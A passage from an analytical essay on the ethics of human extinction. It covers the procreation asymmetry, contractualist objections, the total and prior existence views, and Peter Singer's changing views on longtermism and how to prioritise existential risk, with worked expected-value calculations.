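- A contains one person, at 5.
- B contains the same person at 5, and two others at 1 each.
- C contains the same three people as B, at 5, −1 and 5.

According to the asymmetry, A is not better than B, because extra lives worth living make a world neither better nor worse. C seems better than B, since one person loses two points and another gains four. If A were better than C, it would also be better than B, which it is not. So A is not better than C, even though C contains a miserable life. The asymmetry therefore does not imply that a few miserable lives would make extinction an improvement.

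The same reasoning weakens the case for survival. Suppose that D contains the first person at 6 and a new person at 1, while E contains both at 5. E is better than D because its total is higher and equally shared. E is not better than A, because it only adds a life worth living. D therefore cannot be better than A, even though the first person is a point better off and nobody is worse off. Other benefits of humanity's survival might not count in the comparison for the same reason.

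Frick nevertheless thinks that humanity should survive for as long as possible. He argues that humanity, like languages, cultures and species, is valuable for its own sake, regardless of how many happy lives there are. This would support the essay's view that extinction would be very bad, but not its way of measuring how bad, which is to count lives, such as the 100 billion since Toba.

Philosophers still dispute Frick's account. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, criticise it but judge it more plausible than earlier defences, while the forum post *Against Conditional Beneficence* finds three conceptual errors in it. Jacob Nebel, in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, goes further than Frick and explains how a miserable life could be worse for a person than not existing, even if a happy life would not be better. Beckstead and colleagues call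 almost exactly this claim strange, but they needed to do more than that to reject it.

### Finneron-Burns on what makes extinction wrong

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?*, cites the essay and rejects its main reason for concern. She uses T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and inflict psychological trauma. She accepts only the last two.

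She rejects step 5 of the essay's overall argument, which treats the absence of future people as a real loss because existence can benefit them. She argues that existence is a condition for having any interests, not an interest in itself, so a principle that allows us not to create someone burdens nobody. She can still condemn the creation of the sick child, because that child would exist and could object, while a happy child who is never created could not.

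Simon Beard and Patrick Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, use the case of a miserable life to argue against Finneron-Burns. What matters to such a person is the kind of life they have, rather than existence itself, and a happy person has an interest in that too. They argue that we can fail to do what would be good for someone even if nobody ends up worse off. Finneron-Burns also warns that if possible people had such claims, everyday activities would be wrong because they prevent certain people from existing. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that these claims could carry less weight than those of actual people.

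They admit that none of this would force a committed contractualist to change their mind. Finneron-Burns doesn't refute the essay either, because she asks whether extinction would be wrong, while Beckstead and colleagues ask how bad it would be. A reader could think that losing future generations would be terrible and still deny that it would wrong anyone.

### Three positions on extinction

Émile Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts these disagreements by separating the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it involved suffering or early death. On equivalence views, nothing else could make extinction bad. On further-loss views, the state is also bad, because of everything that will never happen. Pro-extinctionists think the state would be better than humanity's continued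 existence.

Equivalence and further-loss views differ most clearly when everyone freely decides not to have children. An equivalence theorist may see nothing bad in this, while a further-loss theorist could still see an enormous tragedy. Benatar, whom Torres classes as a pro-extinctionist, regards voluntary childlessness as the only acceptable way for humanity to end, though he allows that creating a few more people might be justified to spare the last generation a miserable old age. Torres mostly accepts an equivalence view, classes Scanlon's contractualism as one, and quotes "Preventing Human Extinction" as an example of a further-loss view.

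The Toba comparison bears this out. Torres also calls all three of the essay's authors longtermists, which suits Beckstead's thesis better than the essay.

### The total view, the prior existence view and a compromise

Singer had long been unsure whether possible people should count. On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, including that of people who exist only because of our choice. On the prior existence view, we should count only beings who exist already or will exist whatever we choose. The sick child is a problem for the prior existence view because the child would exist only if the woman conceived now, and so would not count, however much they suffered. The total view implies that conceiving now would be wrong, but it also implies what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, a large enough population whose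 lives are barely worth living would be better.

In the first edition of *Practical Ethics*, Singer tentatively applied the prior existence view to self-conscious beings and the total view to other sentient ones, but he dropped this suggestion in the second edition (1993). He also considered counting an unsatisfied preference as bad and a satisfied one as merely neutral. Since everyone has some unsatisfied preferences, even the best life would then be slightly bad overall, and it would have been better if nobody had ever been born. Singer rejected the model for that reason, much as the essay rejects the idea that existence can only harm.

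By the third edition of *Practical Ethics*, Singer leaned towards the total view, though without much enthusiasm. In an extract published by the National Humanities Center as *Taking Life* (2011), he writes that the total view gives "a consistent, if uncongenial, answer" to problems its critics have not solved. In 2024 he still described the question as open.

In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest that readers who prefer the prior existence view should admit they might be mistaken and give possible future lives some value, for example 10% of the value of a similar life today. They argue that there could be so many future people that reducing the risk of extinction would often still be highly cost-effective.

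Applied to the essay's asteroid, the calculation is

1/1,000,000 × (8,000,000,000 + 10% × 100,000,000,000) = 18,000 expected lives

The table shows how the answer changes with the weight and the number of future lives. The smallest number is roughly what Thorstad's model gives for a constant risk of one in six per century, and the largest comes from Greaves and MacAskill's most modest scenario.

| Weight given to future lives | 50 billion future lives | 100 billion future lives | 100 trillion future lives |
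|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 10% | 13,000 | 18,000 | about 10 million |
| 100% | 58,000 | 108,000 | about 100 million |

A reader who gives future lives a tenth of the usual weight can still reach a very large total, but only if they expect a very long future. At that weight, even if the asteroid search removed the whole risk, it would be a better use of money than the most effective charities only if the future held more than about 1.6 trillion lives.

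Someone who gives the total view some weight in case it is right should arguably also give some weight to Benatar's view. If they thought the two views equally likely, and each future life as bad on Benatar's view as it is good on the total view, the two possibilities would cancel out. The argument therefore needs a reason to take the total view more seriously than Benatar's, such as Singer's judgement that most lives are worth living.

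De Lazari-Radek and Singer add the condition that we must have some understanding of what will reduce the risk. Astronomers have this understanding for asteroids, but it is much harder to get for engineered diseases or technologies that do not yet exist. Giving future lives a tenth of their weight divides a project's expected benefit by ten at most, but a project that does nothing to reduce the risk has no expected benefit, whatever weight those lives get.

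## Singer's 2021 column and his later doubts

The 2013 essay left open how high a priority reducing extinction risk should be and how work on it fits with helping the global poor. Singer discussed both questions in a 2021 column and in several interviews. He worried that extinction may be a poor public face for effective altruism, that it is hard to know which measures would work, and that people could use the goal of preventing extinction to excuse terrible acts. He also suggested that lives that never begin may matter less than lives cut short.

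### The hinge of history

In *The Hinge of History* (2021), Singer responds to a blog post by Holden Karnofsky, then co-CEO of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that researches the best ways to give money away. Karnofsky argued that people alive today may be near the start of the short period in which the galaxy goes from almost lifeless to largely populated. He thought humanity's descendants, possibly digital minds, could build a civilisation lasting tens of billions of years, and he saw a good chance that they would begin to spread this century. Parfit had made a similar claim in 2011, writing that "we live during the hinge of history", though he thought the dangerous period might last a few centuries.

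Singer drew a different lesson from astronomy in 2009, when he wrote that humanity's place in the universe is "not particularly significant". He therefore asks whether Karnofsky's picture is another example of human self-importance. If intelligent life is common, some other species will fill the Milky Way if humans do not. But nobody has found any sign of another intelligent species, and Karnofsky cites a 2018 paper by Oxford researchers to argue that intelligent life is probably extremely rare. Singer concludes that the picture could be true. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) argues that Parfit's claim is false.

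Singer worries about how people might act on the hinge of history idea. He repeats Torres's warning that concern for the survival of the species can make every other problem seem almost insignificant and almost anything that improves the odds seem justified. He writes that Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes, and that the Nazis thought a "Thousand-Year Reich" sufficient reason to exterminate people. He does not suggest that anyone who now holds the idea would accept atrocities, but he adds that Marx did not foresee what a regime would do in his name.

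Singer advises preferring ways of reducing extinction risk that also help people alive now or soon to be. He argues that if this is the hinge of history, reducing poverty and widening access to schooling is about as promising as any other way of improving the future, and that if it is not, the help will still have done good. "Preventing Human Extinction" had mentioned this possibility without endorsing it.

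### The danger of abuse

Several readers answered Singer on the Effective Altruism Forum. One wrote that the comparison with Marx and the Nazis would count against many moral causes, including Singer's own. Someone could have warned the young Singer that people who learned how many billions of farm animals suffer might use this to justify genocide, but the reader doubted that he would have given up the cause. Another reader argued that if a view is dangerous to spread, people should be careful how they present it, but the danger is no reason to think the view false. The same reader thought Singer should also consider the harm his warning could do, since it may make society less willing to protect future people.

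These replies would defeat an argument that longtermism is false, but Singer's column mainly argues for limits on what people may do to pursue its goals. Concern for the far future also involves much larger numbers than most causes do. With 100 trillion future lives, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth 100 million lives in expectation, so by a simple calculation, killing a million people to achieve it would be justified.

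Someone who believes in absolute rights can rule that out on principle, as another reader pointed out, but Singer cannot. In *Peter Singer on being provocative, EA, how his moral views have changed*, an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2019) that he would torture a terrorist's five-year-old daughter if this would stop a nuclear bomb from killing millions. A preference for measures that also help the living is a useful safeguard for someone with that view, because few atrocities would do so. The 2013 essay needed such a safeguard less, because it recommended only ordinary precautions, such as disease surveillance.

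### Can helping the poor do as much?

Singer's claim about poverty and education drew a more damaging reply. One forum reader thought it extremely unlikely that poverty relief would reduce existential risk as effectively as targeted work, such as research on making AI safe, and said that Singer needed to explain why it would. The column gives no evidence for the claim, which is wrong for asteroids because funding telescopes does more to detect them than funding schools.

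A Prindle Institute essay (2022) defends a more modest version. It argues that people can usefully do only so much about specific risks, and that some lack the talent to contribute. For many people, the best way to improve the distant future may therefore be to build fairer societies and help others realise their potential, so that future people can respond better to crises. This is reasonable advice about how to spend one's time, but it applies less well to money, because donors can pay for somebody else's talent.

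Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, seem to offer Singer stronger support. They grant, for the sake of argument, that value rises with the number of good lives and that most of those lives lie in the far future. They question whether humanity would recover from a catastrophe that left survivors, as Parfit's comparison of the two wars assumes. Their measure is

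long-term value ratio = share of all present and future lives lost ÷ share of present lives lost

The ratio for extinction is 100% ÷ 100%, or 1. If a war killed half of humanity but the population recovered, so that only 1% of all lives were lost, the ratio would be 1% ÷ 50%, or 0.02. If the population were instead permanently half what it would otherwise have been, the ratio would again be 1.

Alexandrie and Eden can use the ratio to measure cost-effectiveness because they assume that governments care only about present lives and have already divided their safety budgets accordingly, so that an extra dollar would do the same amount of good for people alive today, whichever risk it was spent on. A donor who also cares about future lives should then choose the risk with the most long-term harm for each present life lost.

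Whether the population recovers depends on how many children the survivors have, and the standard models disagree:

- If social norms fix the size of families, a population that loses half its members stays half as large as it would have been. The ratio is 1.
- If natural resources limit the population, as Malthus thought, survivors have more land each, raise more children and fill the gap. The ratio is below 1, and extinction is the greater concern.
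- In the Barro-Becker model, which economists often use for modern societies, a shortage of workers raises wages. Parents can afford more children, but time spent on children costs them more in lost pay. In one calibration, the ratio is below 1 for losses under about 13% of the population and peaks at just under 2.4 for a loss of about 35%.

A disaster that destroys people and capital in equal proportion leaves wages and wealth per person unchanged. Survivors then have as many children as they would have had anyway, so the loss of population is permanent. Alexandrie gives an asteroid as an example. He says that even in the Malthusian model, the population would not recover if natural resources shrank in the same proportion.

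This changes the comparison between asteroids of different sizes. The odds per century were 1 in 5,000 for an impact that might kill a quarter of humanity and one in a million for one that kills everyone. If the losses were permanent, the expected shares of all future lives lost would be

1/5,000 × 25% = 50 in a million, against 1/1,000,000 × 100% = 1 in a million

If humanity did not recover, the smaller asteroids would be fifty times as great a worry as the extinction-sized one, however long the future might be. If humanity does recover, the extinction-sized asteroid is the greater worry if the future is long enough.

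Alexandrie and Eden also describe a way of helping people now that could match work on extinction. A forum summary of their published chapter, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, sets out the calculation. Bed nets save a life for about $5,000. To keep the amount of capital per person constant, a donor must add about $40,000 of capital for each person saved, for a total of $45,000. A gift of $100 therefore buys 0.0022 of a life. If this raised the population permanently, and the future would otherwise hold 10²⁴ lives, the gain would be

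0.0022 ÷ 8,000,000,000 × 10²⁴ = 2.75 × 10¹¹ lives

Greaves and MacAskill estimated that protection against engineered disease would save 2 × 10⁸ lives per $100, less than a thousandth of Alexandrie and Eden's figure. Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking their figure literally, because it requires the same economic model to hold indefinitely. They use it to argue that at least one alternative could match work on extinction risk, but concede that this alternative may be politically impractical.

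The result gives Singer little support. The gain comes from a permanently larger population, whereas he claims that escaping poverty and getting an education would help humanity through a dangerous period. Birth rates have generally fallen as incomes have risen, so under a method that counts only lives, prosperity might even make the future worse. Nearly nine-tenths of the money also goes on capital, so the result does not apply to bed nets alone. And governments may not have divided their spending in the way the method assumes. If they spend too little on extinction risk even when only present lives are counted, the next dollar spent on it could do an unusually large amount of good.

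Singer's more general advice, to favor work that also helps people now, is easier to defend. The forum summary points out that the same spending on pandemic preparation reduces the chance of mild epidemics, terrible ones and any that might end the species. Disease surveillance therefore meets Singer's test, and no one has to show that funding schools prevents extinction as well as funding telescopes does.

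### Which measures would work?

Singer had doubts about what people could do about some risks well before the column. In 2015 Vox's Dylan Matthews asked him about the threats to humanity that he discusses in his book *The Most Good You Can Do*. According to the excerpt in *June Open Thread*, a forum discussion, Singer thought there was a "reasonable story" about reducing the risk from asteroids by finding them and then working out how to deflect them. He thought the best strategy against bioterrorism would be harder to find, and he found it very hard to see, at that stage, what anyone could do about a takeover by artificial intelligence.

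He said much the same in 2019. He told Wiblin and colleagues that people have a good idea how to reduce the risks from asteroids and nuclear weapons, and perhaps pandemics. He was happy for "quite a lot" of the movement's resources to go to reducing them. He was less sure about superintelligent AI. Some researchers had told him that it was probably about fifty years away, and that people would know much more about how to make it safe in twenty or thirty years. Wiblin replied that forecasts ranged from ten years to a hundred, so some people should start work now as insurance. Singer did not object, but called this a relatively modest investment.

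The case for waiting depends heavily on the forecast. In extracts published on Singer's page about an episode of *Lives Well Lived*, the podcast he hosts with de Lazari-Radek, MacAskill says AI will more likely than not automate research and development. He expects enormous change, perhaps within five or ten years. If he is right, thirty years would be far too long to wait. Singer only asks questions in these extracts, so they do not show whether he has changed his own forecast.

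The essay had already conceded that it was very hard to find specific projects worth supporting. Singer later made this point more precise by separating risks with a known remedy from those without one, and by naming AI, which the essay never did. He still did not explain how a donor should compare a very uncertain project with a reliable one. Oxford Political Review's *Is AI Safety Rather Speculative Long-Termism* (2019) describes this difficulty. If even a tiny cut in existential risk outweighs saving a million lives, a consequentialist such as Singer, who judges acts by their results, should find that especially hard to ignore.

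On 30 July 2024, Singer answered readers' questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader asked whether there was a principled point at which to stop following expected value to strange conclusions, such as the astronomical value of reducing existential risk. Singer admitted that he had no good answer, and called the one he gave "more pragmatic than principled".

### The public face of effective altruism

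Asked in the same session what effective altruism was getting most wrong, Singer replied that it placed too much emphasis on longtermism. "I'm not against longtermism at all", he added, and he agreed that people neglect future beings as they neglect distant strangers and animals. His concern was pragmatic. He thought that if the movement seemed to be mostly about the far future, it would put off people who might otherwise learn that some ways of doing good are hundreds of times more effective than others. He thought the movement had begun to learn this lesson.

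He had worried about the same thing in 2019, when he told Wiblin and colleagues that only a narrow group would respond to appeals about extinction. Wiblin, who works mainly on long-term risks, answered that a narrow group might be what such work needs, since the work depends on a few influential people in policy and research. He suggested that the two camps could use different names. Singer agreed that this might help, but thought longtermists would also benefit from a broad movement. Many people join animal charities because they love cats and dogs, and some of them later start helping farm animals, which are far more numerous. In the same way, people might come to effective altruism to help the poor and stay to work on extinction.

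Singer supports this claim about recruitment with an analogy rather than evidence. The claim is compatible with everything in the 2013 essay, which does not address how the movement should present itself. A longtermist could fully accept Singer's claim and talk mostly about malaria in public.

### An appeal to governments

Singer told forum readers that the movement put too much emphasis on longtermism. Less than two weeks later, he published a column in which he asked governments to do far more about extinction. A conference in Budva, Montenegro, prompted the column. The Center for the Study of Bioethics' *Existential Threats and Other Disasters* dates the conference to 30–31 May 2024 and lists Singer's talk on the need for a consequentialist approach. Singer was in the small group that drafted the participants' appeal.

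In his Bangkok Post column, *Will humans survive the next 100 years?*, Singer reports that the appeal names bioterrorism, climate change and an artificial superintelligence "not aligned with our values", and accuses governments of not treating these risks with the seriousness or urgency they deserve. The appeal cites Ord's estimates that the risk this century is one in six and that less than 0.001% of world output is spent on reducing it. Ord has suggested spending 1%, a thousand times as much, and Singer comments that "it would be hard to argue that it is too much". Singer, Rakić and colleagues repeat the appeal and the comment in *Preventing Existential Risks and Other Disasters* (2025).

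Ord's one in six is his estimate of the chance of any kind of existential catastrophe, but both texts describe it as the chance of human extinction. The chance of extinction alone must be lower, but it is unclear by how much.

Singer's two positions conflict less than they seem to, because in the column he is telling governments how to spend public money, while on the forum he was telling a charitable movement how to attract members. But he would spend 1% of world output, nearly a trillion dollars a year, so he clearly does not regard preventing extinction as a minor cause.

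### "Still an open question"

Marchese (2024) asked Singer about longtermism in *Peter Singer*, a *New York Times* interview from November 2024. Singer replied that it makes no difference when suffering occurs. He said that if he could be certain of preventing more suffering in a thousand years than today, that would be the right thing to do, but that nobody has such certainty. He also said "I think it's still an open question" whether it is as bad for a happy life never to begin as for an existing being to lose the chance of one.

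He also called extinction a "tragic loss", but said he had no good answer to how it compares with tragedies that might befall a billion people now, and that it could be reasonable to focus on the present. This clearly differs from the 2013 essay, in which he and his co-authors found it plausible to call the deaths from a Toba eruption that killed everyone "trivial" beside the loss of all later generations. But it is not a complete reversal, because the essay's argument about the sick child concerns whether existence can benefit someone at all. A person can accept that existence can be a benefit and still think that creating a happy life matters less than saving one.

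Singer's doubt went back decades. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he had tried to defend an alternative to the total view in the 1970s, that Parfit's criticism of that alternative was devastating, and that he had been uncertain ever since. Soon after Parfit's death in 2017, Singer told Linch, in *How To Do Good*, that the problem of the best population size "baffles me still", and added that the priority of existential risk depends partly on how much weight possible people deserve. Singer was usually less confident on this point on his own than in the essay he wrote with Beckstead and Wage.

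Singer later drew a different conclusion from the uncertainty. In 2019 he reasoned that he had to give future lives significant weight because the total view might be right, and that with so many lives at stake, the expected value became very great. He said he accepted this argument, which came from his 2014 book with de Lazari-Radek. In 2024 he said only that it could be reasonable to focus on the present, where people can be more confident of what they are doing. Yet he did not trust the common feeling that the distant future matters less. He told Marchese that our ancestors could do nothing about the distant future, so they evolved no strong intuitions in its favour.

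The question was still being debated publicly in February 2025, when Singer joined the Australian politician Andrew Leigh on the podcast Principle of Charity. Metacast's *Should We Care About Existential Risk?* (2025) describes the topic as whether to help the poorest people today or divert resources to risks that could prevent countless generations from existing.

There would still be a case for reducing extinction risk even if unborn lives counted for nothing. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, a forum post, points out that extinction would also mean the premature deaths of everyone alive (7.6 billion people at the time), and that even fairly small reductions in its probability could be highly cost-effective.

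Ord's 1% provides a test. World output is about $12,000 per person, so 1% of it comes to roughly $96 trillion over a century. Suppose that the one in six risk were entirely a risk of killing all eight billion people, and that the money removed a tenth of it:

$96 trillion ÷ (1/10 × 1/6 × 8,000,000,000 people) = $720,000 per life saved

Governments that value a life at $9 million could justify the spending for the sake of living people alone, but a donor who can save a life with bed nets for $5,000 could not. This comparison assumes that the spending would work, and the true cost per life would be higher because some existential catastrophes would leave survivors. Still, it shows how Singer can ask governments for a thousandfold increase without settling what future lives are worth. For a donor, the value of future lives can determine whether to fund bed nets or efforts to reduce extinction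 risk.
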